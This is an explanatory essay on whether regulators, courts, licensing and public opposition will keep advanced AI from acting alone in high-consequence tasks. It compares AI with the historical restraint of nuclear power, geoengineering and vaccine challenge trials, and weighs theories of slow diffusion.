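# Will institutions, lawsuits and public opinion keep advanced AI out of everyday use?

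## What the forecast says and what would count as its coming true

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people otherwise do by thinking, such as answering questions, writing programs, reading medical scans or steering a car. This forecast is about what societies will let AI do, whereas most predictions about AI are about how capable it will become. Its supporters expect regulators, courts, professional bodies, cautious employers and a wary public to confine advanced AI to a limited role for decades, however good the technology gets, much as happened with nuclear power. Their opponents expect the prospect of profit and competition between firms and between states to gradually overcome that resistance.

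*AI does not absolve us of helping animals*, an essay about farm animals in the newsletter Regression to the Meat, contains one of the bluntest statements of the forecast. Its writer, a researcher, expects "risk-averse regulations" to curtail AI sharply within the writer's lifetime, and sketches how this might happen over the next 10 to 50 years. First, language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, improve quickly and people find new uses for them. Then dozens or hundreds of people die in AI-related accidents or terrorism. For example, an AI assistant crashes a plane while the pilot sleeps, or a driverless truck hits a school. Such an accident is a warning shot, an event that changes how the public and officials see a technology. After that, lawyers take over. The writer, a self-described techno-optimist of sorts, would be sorry to see this happen.

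Others expect something similar for different reasons. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in technology companies, thinks AI will displace workers far more slowly than people fear because so many American jobs are "licensed or unionized or civil service", according to Burleigh (2025), in *Billionaire investor Marc Andreessen says AI destroying jobs and making everyone poor...* In a 2023 post that Fortune (2023) quoted, he called AI "already illegal" across most of the economy. Heninger, in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, thinks AI research could be stopped by a regulatory ratchet, in which officials keep adding safety rules and seldom remove any, so costs keep rising. The rest of society would carry on as before. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect AI's effects to take decades even without a clampdown, because organisations change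 slowly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet.

These are different predictions. A research ban, a rule that only doctors may prescribe and a slow-moving personnel department would produce very different evidence, so it helps to split the forecast into strong, middle and weak versions and give each its own test.

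### Three versions and their tests

In the strong version of the forecast, advanced AI stays largely inside laboratories and research settings. The test is whether ordinary people and firms use it. They do, so the strong version, read literally, is already false. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026.

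Two narrower claims are still open. The first, from the farm-animal essay, is that a clampdown will follow wide use, so today's user numbers can't count against it. It will have come true if governments or courts take popular systems off the market, or cut them down to trivial functions, and use then stays low for years. The second is that only frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, will be kept from the general public. Developers have already withheld some of these for a while. A delay of months would be unremarkable, but a gap of many years between what a developer runs internally and what anyone else can use would confirm the claim. Open-weight models make such a gap harder to maintain, since anyone with the hardware can download their trained parameters and run them.

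Most of the current disagreement is about the middle version, in which AI spreads widely but institutions keep it from deciding or acting alone in high-consequence tasks. These are tasks in which an error can lead to death, ill health, loss of liberty or a large financial loss. A workable test is whether an AI may prescribe a drug, drive a car or sign a contract with no human approving each act. If a doctor must approve every prescription before it goes out, the middle version holds, even if the doctor always agrees with the AI. Reviewing a sample of last week's prescriptions wouldn't be enough, because the patients would already have had the drugs.

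Driving has passed this test in some places. By September 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo was running its driverless service in 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In October, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could download the app and hail a car without an invitation.

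Prescribing has only recently become a borderline case. In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes first-time acne prescriptions (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The pilot is therefore consistent with the middle version of the forecast only for its first 100 patients. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) describes Utah pilots by four companies, including Nolla. The state's other new pilots cover prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*).

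Contracts are the odd case, because machines have been making them for years in share trading. Trading programs buy and sell shares too fast for anyone to approve each deal. Automated trading may have played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite the response as a good example of regulation. Regulators let automated trading continue but introduced curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too violently.

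The middle version already has a counterexample, but one seems too few to refute it. Acne treatment is about as mild as prescribing gets, and a state can end a pilot. A fairer test would set a date and measure AI's share of each activity. For example, the middle version would be right in substance if, in 2045, AI acting alone writes a few per cent of prescriptions, drives a few per cent of the miles and commits its owners to hardly any large contracts outside the financial markets. It would be wrong if the shares were a third or more across most rich countries. These particular numbers are debatable, but without some number almost any outcome could be counted as confirmation.

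In the weak version of the forecast, AI reaches every kind of work, but over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect roughly this, though they also lean towards the middle version when they predict that slow spread will "continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks". Counting users is a poor test, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month counts as a user without having changed how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to measure how intensively people use AI. The weak version will have failed if, by the mid-2030s, AI does a large share of the work in hospitals, courts, government offices and building firms, as well as in software companies. It will have held if those sectors are still reorganizing around AI in 2050.

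Either the middle or the weak version could come true without the other. If AI reached every clinic and law office within five years as an adviser whose every proposal a human signs, the middle version would be true and the weak one false. If it instead won full authority in every field, but only forty years from now, the reverse would hold. Figures on how fast AI is spreading are therefore a poor guide to how much authority it will get.

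### Capability, deployment and transformation

Some of the quarrel comes from people predicting different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, separate three stages:

- Capability existence is the moment when a system that can do the thing first exists, probably inside the company that developed it.
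- Operational deployment comes when widely used products or workflows include the capability. (Deployment on its own is a looser word. It means putting a system to use outside the organisation that built it, or outside research and testing.)
- Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become measurable on a large scale.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. They call people "economic skeptics" if they doubt that powerful AI, whenever it comes, will quickly change the economy. These skeptics may expect powerful AI soon but not expect it to transform the economy until the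 2040s or later.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path differently, into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. For example, invention would be researchers developing a new AI method that can diagnose diseases from symptoms and test results. Innovation would be a company using that method to build a product that a clinic could connect to its patient records. In a study, the product might then name the right disease more often than physicians do.

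The capability now exists, but the product still may not treat anybody. It has no medical licence, the regulator may not have cleared it, its maker may have found no insurer, and any hospital that let it act alone would take the blame for its mistakes. One hospital buying it to give physicians a second opinion would be adoption, and most hospitals doing the same over the years would be diffusion, but the model would still never have treated a patient on its own. Andreessen describes this situation when he calls ChatGPT a better doctor than your own, "with almost a hundred percent certainty", and complains that "it can't be your doctor". His certainty deserves some suspicion, given his investments in AI, but the gap he describes is possible.

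There is a real gap of this kind in the software that officials and insurers use to predict who will commit a crime, who will file a claim, or which child is at risk of maltreatment. This software lags decades behind what developers could build. Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 such applications. Most use simple statistical models, usually regression, with a few hand-picked inputs. More complex machine learning is rare, and they found no transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the lag to safety, since it is hard to foresee during testing how a complex, opaque model will behave in every situation it later encounters.

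In these terms, the strong version is that AI is blocked between capability and deployment, and the weak version is that there is a long delay between deployment and transformation. In the middle version, AI is deployed and may even diffuse, but it isn't given authority. This version fits neither scheme well because neither has a separate stage for authority.

The gaps may also shrink. Sarma and colleagues note that software can reach users almost instantly through the cloud, and that a sufficiently capable system might help deploy itself. A hospital that needs ten years to reorganise its records around an AI might need far less if the AI did the reorganising, though a regulator would still have to license the AI.

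### What might hold AI back, and what only looks the same

The forecast rests on six kinds of constraint:

- Approval rules make a product wait for a regulator's consent or meet set requirements, as with the Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices in the United States or the European Union's AI Act for high-risk systems.
- Professional licensing reserves acts such as prescribing, or arguing a case in court, for people who have qualified to do them.
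- Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, can make a firm afraid to let AI act, and insurers can make it dearer still by charging heavily for the risk or refusing it.
- Organisational caution keeps managers from using what the law already allows, because they fear errors or dread the upheaval.
- Public opposition works through voters, unions and customers, who can press for limits or just refuse the product.
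- Restrictions on model release keep the most capable models from general use, whether a developer or a government imposes them.

When constraints like these stop a technology completely, the research group AI Impacts calls it a "resisted technological temptation", meaning a valuable technology that people do not pursue because it would harm others.

Slow uptake alone doesn't show that any of the six is at work. A hospital may not use an AI system because the law forbids it, because the system makes too many mistakes, or because it saves nobody any time. Outsiders would see the same slow uptake in each case. In *Five Worlds of AI*, Aaronson and Barak distinguish such causes within a scenario they call AI-Fizzle, where AI disappoints in the way nuclear power did. They ask whether AI could "fizzle by political fiat", and also describe a fizzle in which the cost of reliable performance rises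 so much that people remain the better choice for most jobs. Only the fizzle by fiat would count as the forecast coming true, because the forecast is supposed to hold however capable AI becomes.

When an institution rejects an AI tool because it doesn't work, the decision can easily look like timidity. Epic, a company that sells software to hospitals, built a tool to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped physicians with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that one of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so in testing the tool was partly relying on physicians' own diagnoses. A hospital would have been right to reject it. General-purpose models have had weaknesses too. Bengio and colleagues noted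 that in early 2026 these models could answer expert-level science questions but still struggled to count the objects in a picture or to recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. Such weaknesses can disappear within a model generation or two, so an institution that keeps refusing to use AI because of them may soon be doing so only out of habit.

Lack of usefulness is harder to spot, because a model can score well on tests and still be of little use at work. The language model GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent of people taking the American bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this is very little evidence of whether it could practise law. The exam tests memorised knowledge, which language models are good at, and mostly leaves out the skills a lawyer uses with clients and filings. A law firm that didn't adopt GPT-4 may have tried it and found it not much help, without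 licensing rules affecting the decision.

Comparing places with different rules is probably the best way to tell these causes apart. If doctors in Utah come to rely on an AI prescriber that a neighbouring state forbids, the law is keeping it out of that state. If doctors ignore it even where it is allowed, the cause is more likely the product or the habits of hospitals.

The timing of rule changes is also evidence, since a rule that exists only because the technology is unreliable should loosen as the error rate falls. Utah built this loosening into the Nolla pilot, with steps at 100 and 500 patients. Under a regulatory ratchet, rules stay the same or tighten regardless of the error rate. The middle version of the forecast would therefore look weaker if other regulators copied Utah's steps and loosened their rules on reaching them. It would look much stronger if one bad accident froze such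 pilots at the stage where a physician signs everything, and they were still there ten years later even though the AI hardly ever made a mistake.

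## Technologies that were held back, and whether AI resembles them

People who expect institutions to hold AI back mostly argue from history. Their first example is nuclear power, from which they draw rather different forecasts.

The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund, put the chance of AGI by 1 January 2043 at 20 per cent and offered prizes to anyone who could change its mind. Trevor Klee proposed 2 per cent in his 2022 entry. He expected "intermediate" AIs, each good at particular tasks, to take over parts of the economy first. One of them would then cause a well-publicised mishap or be involved in an alarming military incident, the public would turn against AI, and regulators would delay AGI by "a few decades at least". In one of his scenarios, a school's automatic security system keeps the doors locked during a shooting while pupils try to get out. In another, a drug cartel uses AI to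 design new kinds of methamphetamine. Klee didn't think any one of these incidents would end AI development, but he thought the rules that followed could make a new model as expensive to develop as a new drug, or even a new nuclear plant if people were frightened enough. He admitted he didn't see how anyone could put an exact probability on AGI by 2043, so his 2 per cent probably means little more than "very unlikely".

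Heninger looks further ahead and calls a halt to AI plausible, but gives no probability. He points to nuclear power in the United States, where, by his account, no new plants were built between 1978 and 2023 because ever-stricter rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, made them unprofitable. The economy kept growing during that time, though someone told of the halt in 1978 might have guessed that a nuclear war or an economic collapse would cause it. Most of the pauses Heninger knows of have lasted about 50 years, which he considers useful evidence about a 100-year pause in AI but very weak evidence about a 1,000-year one.

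The farm-animal essay, which looks 10 to 50 years ahead, focuses more on what nuclear power became than on when it stalled. About 440 plants produce roughly 9 per cent of the world's electricity. That is a large amount of power, but it didn't remake civilisation, and the essay predicts that AI will end up in a similar position.

### Nuclear power and the ratchet

Heninger also wrote the three case studies in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), on nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials. To estimate what the United States lost by not building more nuclear plants, he supposes that new ones had replaced coal for a fifth of its electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year. He thinks that under different regulation nuclear power could have cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. That would have saved $16 billion a year, or 4% of the roughly $400 billion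 Americans spend on electricity. Cleaner air would also have prevented around 20,000 early deaths a year.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the new plants would have replaced coal. If they had replaced natural gas, they would have prevented about 2,000 deaths a year and saved hardly any money directly. Gas is arguably the better comparison for recent years, since coal's share of American electricity generation fell from 45 to 20 per cent between 2010 and 2022, while gas rose from 24 to 40 per cent.

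American opponents of nuclear power never won a national ban. Local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s, and campaigns like theirs grew into national organisations, but in Heninger's account the NRC's tightening rules ended construction. Italy and Germany instead gave up nuclear power through open political decisions. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, after the Chernobyl disaster, and by 1990 the country had shut all four of its plants. Germany's government chose to phase out its reactors after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, where the Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's plants cost $3.4 billion a year in running costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 more deaths a year from dirtier air. The estimated benefit from avoiding nuclear waste and accident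 risk was $0.2 billion a year.

Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) describes how the American ratchet affected building sites. Regulators had 21 guides to acceptable designs and building practices in 1971, and 143 by 1978. Many of the new rules dealt with hazards that earlier designers had overlooked, such as earthquakes and tornadoes. But regulators often applied them to half-finished plants, so crews tore out completed work, waited for engineers to redraw the plans, and started again. A 1980 study found that workers at nuclear sites lost or wasted nearly 75 per cent of their hours.

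The Nuclear Regulatory Commission once proposed to stop regulating materials that would expose a person to no more than 1 millirem of radiation a year, a tiny fraction of what Americans already receive. Citizens at public meetings called for the commissioners to resign or face criminal charges, five states banned such waste from their landfills, and the commission dropped the proposal.

### Three Mile Island and the price of a reactor

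In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, less than two weeks after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant. Nobody died, and Klee notes no clear rise in cancer nearby afterwards. But 200,000 people protested against nuclear power in New York that September, and the United States authorised no new reactors between 1979 and 2012. Klee forecasts essentially the same course for AI.

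But the nuclear industry was in serious trouble before the 1979 accident. Utilities placed their last reactor order in 1978, and they later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973 (Koomey and Hultman, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...*, 2011). Of all the American reactors that utilities cancelled between 1960 and 2010, they had cancelled 40 per cent by the time of the accident (Koomey and Hultman, 2011; Hultman and Koomey, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2013).

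The two researchers put more weight on economics. Demand for electricity grew by about 7 per cent a year in the 1960s, and utilities ordered reactors expecting this to continue. Growth slowed to about 3 per cent after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Utilities aim for 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than peak demand requires, but by 1975 they had 35 per cent more, and the surplus stayed at 30 per cent or above through 1984. Interest rates then peaked at around 20 per cent. At that rate a debt doubles in about four years, and most reactors begun in the mid-1970s took ten years or more to build. A 1978 law also opened the market to independent power companies, so investors began to bear risks that utilities had previously passed on to their customers.

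Koomey and Hultman accept that the Three Mile Island accident made half-built plants slower and more expensive to finish and permanently damaged the industry's credibility, but they think the other causes mattered more in total. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argue instead that the accident itself halted the growth of the American fleet and stifled innovation. They estimate that 2.3 million early deaths could have been avoided had nuclear power displaced fossil fuels. But their claim that the accident halted growth is hard to reconcile with the order records, because utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered in the five years before it.

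Sources also disagree about how much of the cost is due to regulation. The cost of building American nuclear plants rose about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. In *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) attribute this to stricter rules, more expensive labour and materials, and a lack of standard designs. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws lessons from Heninger's three cases, overstates the role of regulation by attributing the tenfold rise to safety oversight.

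The most detailed accounting is in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), which splits the cost of one standard type of plant into 61 items and compares 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings made up 72 per cent of the increase. New safety rules, constant redesign, poor planning and low morale all contributed to this, but the researchers couldn't separate their effects for the plant as a whole. For the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, they estimated that disruption caused directly by safety inspections and checks accounted for about 30 per cent of the cost increase between 1976 and 2017.

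That 30 per cent applies only to the containment building, whose direct cost was 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's total, but the Institute for Progress quotes it as if it applied to whole plants. But safety rules probably also had some influence on design changes and morale, which the researchers counted separately. According to a 1980 study, regulation raised plant costs by 176 per cent, nearly tripling them, between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. Even if that is right, it leaves more than another tripling to explain.

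Not all the rules were excessive. The Cato Institute, a think tank usually hostile to regulation, concedes that some followed real events, such as a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and that nobody knows whether the rules as a whole were worth their cost. If some of the expense was necessary to make reactors safe, then nuclear power only partly fits the description of a resisted temptation. It also cost more than its supporters had hoped, and so partly fizzled in Aaronson and Barak's sense of the word.

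### Resistance that stopped at the border

Several other countries with the same technology kept building nuclear plants after the same accidents. France produces about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, under a plan that its government announced in the 1970s without a public or parliamentary debate. French protesters were numerous but achieved much less than German ones.

China is the clearest case. Liu and colleagues found that the cost of building reactors there had halved by the early 2000s and stayed roughly flat afterwards. Chinese firms now typically take five or six years to build a reactor, while French and American firms take roughly twice as long. China had 58 operating reactors in 2024, and its government has approved around ten new ones a year since 2022. Liu and colleagues credit stable rules, cheap state finance and a deliberate effort to make components domestically.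 After Fukushima, China adopted more advanced safety features and kept building reactors.

Costs also fell in South Korea, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, which summarises a study of 349 reactors in seven countries. *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) argues that the study left out interest payments and cherry-picked its data. Independent audits of Asian cost figures are also rare. Still, the reactors exist, and a country that found them ruinously expensive would not keep approving ten a year.

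This is a problem for Klee's argument in particular. He argued that China would follow the West in suppressing AI, because Chinese officials would hear Western officials worry about a rival source of power and act to protect their own. They might, but in the case on which he based his forecast, China watched the West pull back out of fear and then overtook most Western countries.

Even in the United States, restrictions on nuclear power have started to loosen. A presidential order requires the NRC to review all its rules, and by July 2026 it had more than 25 revisions under way, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026). Utilities are trying to reopen three closed plants, largely because data centres need the electricity, according to ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026). One of them is the undamaged reactor at Three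 Mile Island, which went back into service in 1985 and ran until September 2019, in a period when cheap gas was pushing nuclear plants into retirement (Physics Today). It is now called the Crane Clean Energy Center, and its owner plans to restart it in 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). In September 2026 the NRC found that the restart would do no significant environmental harm, World Nuclear News reported.

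The AI Now Institute, in *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence*, objects that the White House got the changes it wanted by stripping the regulator of its independence. Loosening rules is also easier than building reactors, so the nuclear revival may still disappoint. The restraint lasted more than four decades, as the forecast about AI requires, but it began to weaken once demand was strong enough, as the forecast's opponents would expect.

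### Geoengineering and vaccine trials

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate to counteract global warming. The usual proposal is to spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts put the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. A single large country might see a net gain of about $10 billion a year, so several could afford to go ahead alone. As of March 2023, no country had done so.

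Scientists did the most to hold back geoengineering. Before 2006 they had a taboo on even publishing about it, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 a year. Between 2010 and March 2023 researchers tried twice to test the idea outdoors, but neither test took place. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, the international climate reports they write don't recommend experiments, and government funders tend to follow those reports. When someone proposes an experiment, environmental groups lobby advisory committees and governments to refuse it. Governments won't use the technology because nobody has shown that it is safe, which can't be done without experiments.

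AI Impacts isn't surprised that no government has gone ahead yet. These particles would take effect within months or a few years, and warming isn't yet very expensive, so a government loses little by waiting. The trillions are also an estimate for something nobody has tried.

Human challenge trials for vaccines are a less clear case. Researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease, which is much quicker than waiting for people to catch it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 38,000 people from 166 countries offered to take part. Researchers ran only one such trial, after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have made the vaccines available two months earlier, saving the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion and 90,000 to 110,000 lives. A second method in the same study, which compares monthly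 deaths before and after vaccination, gives an estimate of only 20,000 lives saved.

Even the lower number may be too high. The estimate assumes that researchers could have finished their preparations by July 2020, but the study gives eight months as the fastest possible preparation and 12 to 18 months as typical. If they had started in January 2020, eight months of preparation and a two-month trial would have taken them to November, when Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial.

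Medical research on people needs approval from ethics boards, and these boards have held back challenge trials, in which volunteers are deliberately infected. Congress set up the American system of boards in 1974, after scandals such as the Tuskegee study of syphilis. The boards have never stopped challenge trials altogether. About 30 now start each year, or 2 per cent of all trials for infectious diseases, according to PharmaVoice.

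### How the restraint worked

Officials are blamed if they approve something that does harm, but hardly anyone notices if they reject something that would have done good. AI Impacts finds this asymmetry in both nuclear regulation and ethics boards. If an official gives a life saved by approval a tenth of the weight of a life lost through it, that official will reject anything that saves fewer than ten people for every one it kills. The tenth is only an illustration, and the real figure is unknown. The asymmetry is even stronger for members of an ethics board, because they share little of the prestige when research succeeds. In the United States they also don't have to justify a refusal, and researchers can't appeal.

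This should carry over to AI better than anything else in the three cases, since it depends on how people blame officials rather than on anything specific to nuclear technology. But it only applies where an official has to give consent. A hospital regulator can delay an application for an AI doctor for years, but nobody needs to approve a chatbot that drafts letters.

Accidents are a less dependable cause of restrictions. Fukushima led Germany to close its reactors and China to improve its own, while Japan shut all of its reactors down and later restarted some. Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement and a Green party, which probably explains much of the difference. AI Impacts is unsure whether famous accidents cause opposition or mainly give existing opponents a memorable example. The effect of an AI accident may therefore depend less on how many people die than on which groups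 are already organised to make use of it.

A taboo among scientists held back geoengineering research while the field was tiny, but it was fragile enough for one eminent person to break. AI already has a huge body of research and thousands of people with careers in it, so it is probably too late for a taboo on the whole subject.

The last mechanism is that a technology people don't use doesn't improve. Engineers often assume that cost follows the formula C = a·x^(−b), where x is the total amount built so far and a and b are constants. Each doubling of x then cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. AI Impacts argues that regulation and protest interrupted this process for nuclear power from about 1970 by leaving builders fewer plants and small experiments to learn from.

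A shortage of building only partly explains why American nuclear plants became more expensive. Eash-Gates and colleagues calculated a learning rate of minus 115 per cent, meaning that the cost of a plant rose to 2.15 times its previous level with each doubling of capacity. Costs were climbing while utilities were building quickly, so a shortage of building can't have started the rise, though it made the rise worse later. By the time Georgia's Vogtle plant began adding two reactors in 2013, American firms had lost much of their experience, and one contractor was unprepared for how hard nuclear work is.

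### Where AI differs

A nuclear plant takes years to build, in one place and in full view of its neighbours, whereas a trained AI model is a file that developers can copy to another country in an afternoon. A regulator who stops one copy hasn't stopped the rest. AI Impacts points out that inspectors may also struggle to tell what a data centre is being used for, because training a new AI can look much like updating a search engine.

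Heninger replies that a regulator could restrict the hardware. Training a leading model takes many specialised chips, and at several stages of the supply chain only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. That is a tighter bottleneck than nuclear power had. But restricting chips is much better suited to stopping new models than to controlling how people use existing ones, and better algorithms could make the restriction less effective by reducing the number of chips a model needs.

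A bigger difference is that a firm that builds or uses an AI can keep a good part of the gain, so it has a reason to lobby, sue and look for loopholes. Much of the benefit of nuclear power, by contrast, is cleaner air, which utilities can't charge for. AI Impacts regards this as the biggest doubt about its own cases, because the gains were spread so widely that it isn't clear how tempted anyone was. Pfizer and Moderna are a partial exception, since each could probably have made billions of dollars more from an earlier vaccine, but that didn't affect the ethics boards.

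AI has hundreds of millions of users, who would notice if it went away, whereas electricity customers can't tell whether their power came from uranium or gas. But wide use doesn't guarantee that a technology will stay available, since Germany and Italy both closed working nuclear reactors.

The nuclear ratchet restrained the construction of new plants. Old American plants kept running and still supply about a fifth of the country's electricity. The equivalent for AI would be a freeze on new models while everyone kept using the old ones, which is roughly what Klee and Heninger have in mind. Challenge trials are the better precedent for the middle version of the forecast, because the method works and people volunteer for it, but a committee still has to approve each trial.

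### Hand-picked cases

AI Impacts looked for technologies that people had held back. That is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it can't show how often restraint happens. The case studies would read the same whether societies had held back three of 300 technologies they feared or three of four.

Heninger acknowledges that most technologies never face a ban or crippling regulation. But he argues that most aren't frightening either, and that AI belongs with the frightening ones, such as biological weapons and human cloning, where bans sometimes work. It is hard to decide afterwards which technologies were frightening, because a technology that spreads widely tends to stop sounding dangerous. A fair count would start from lists of what alarmed people at the time, drawn up without looking at how things turned out. It would also treat countries separately, because Italy held back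 nuclear power while China did not, and looking at only one of them would determine the conclusion.

Klee's forecast shows how much the missing number matters. For a backlash to lower the probability of AGI by 2043 from 20 per cent to 2, it has to prevent AGI in nine out of ten of the futures in which AGI would otherwise arrive by then. It would have to come early enough, last long enough and reach every country capable of building AGI. The backlash against nuclear power, his main example, did not reach every country capable of building reactors.

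## Theory: limits on the speed of adoption against the pressure to adopt

A handful of past cases can't settle whether a backlash against AI would spread that widely, so both sides also argue from theory. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why AI might spread slowly even if nobody tried to stop it. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who study the economics of AI, explain why a country might find that it loses too much by trying to stop AI. Both arguments could be right, because the first is mostly about how fast people change their work and the second is about how long governments can keep resisting AI.

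### Why good AI might still spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, begins with safety. Developers improve a product by releasing it, seeing where it fails and fixing the failures. This can go very fast if failures are harmless. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human in hours by playing against itself. If a failure can kill someone, each round has to stay small, which is why self-driving cars took more than two decades to go through much the same process.

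Better models haven't removed this problem as quickly as one might expect. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan considers an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) that succeeds 70 per cent of the time. It might succeed every time on 70 per cent of tasks, so a company could give it those and keep the rest. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, which would make it nearly useless without someone checking its work. None of the standard tests his team looked at show which kind of agent it is.

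So the team measured reliability separately, with about a dozen metrics, such as whether an agent gives consistent results and whether it can tell that it has failed. Across models that three leading companies released over roughly two years, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that for now an agent can be general-purpose, unsupervised or trusted with high stakes, but only two of these at once. Better agents could change that.

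Organisations also change slowly. The economic historian Paul David found that electricity had hardly any visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove all the machines through belts and gears. At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric one, kept everything else, and gained little. The gains came when they realised they could send power wherever they wanted, and rearranged the whole factory around the production line. They then had to hire and train people differently, and give workers more freedom to make decisions.

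This is good evidence for delay but hardly any for resistance. In David's account, adoption was slow because owners hadn't worked out what to do with electricity, and regulators played no part. Once owners had worked it out, they didn't need approval each time they ran a motor. Electrification therefore supports the weak version of the forecast and, if anything, counts slightly against the middle one. Some of the 40 years must also have been due to the need for new buildings, since an owner with a working factory had little reason to pull it down. A company that adopts AI mostly has to replace software and habits. That may be quicker, though large organisations can be slow to change even a payroll system.

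Much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. An experienced nurse knows which surgeon wants a phone call at three in the morning, and a claims clerk knows which form the regional office ignores. A model can't learn this by reading. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that developers will have to learn it inside each industry, and for complicated work inside each organisation. Companies could speed this up by pooling what they know, but many won't want to give sensitive data to an AI firm, and in health care the law may forbid it.

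Other knowledge doesn't exist yet, and people can only get it by experimenting on each other. A new treatment may need trials with thousands of patients over 10 to 15 years. An AI could propose a thousand cancer drugs in an afternoon, but doctors would still have to wait to see whether the drugs kept patients alive. The same goes for a new tax or a new way of teaching children to read. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly.

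Finally, the task that AI speeds up may not be the bottleneck. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility when it breaks. If AI cut the coding time to zero, an engineer could produce at most 50% more. The gain may be smaller still in law. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, argue that cheaper legal work won't by default get clients the results they want for less money. Rules about who may practise law can keep AI tools from consumers. Lawyers also work against each other, so if both sides can afford twice as many filings, the dispute lasts longer.

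### Which versions of the forecast this supports

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument directly supports the weak version but not the strong one. They compare AI with the Industrial Revolution, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they agree with AI's boosters that it won't shrink into a niche product as cryptocurrency did.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will spread slowly in high-consequence tasks, and they want people to stay in control. But they don't think a person should approve every action. They think that loses most of the benefit of automation, so either the person approves everything without checking or the firm loses to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-outs. Suppose a hospital in 2045 lets an AI prescribe by itself and has doctors audit it every month. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that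 the doctors were in control, but the middle version would have failed. Their argument therefore supports the middle version for as long as AI is unreliable or the law forbids it to act, but it is a much weaker reason to think that the middle version will last.

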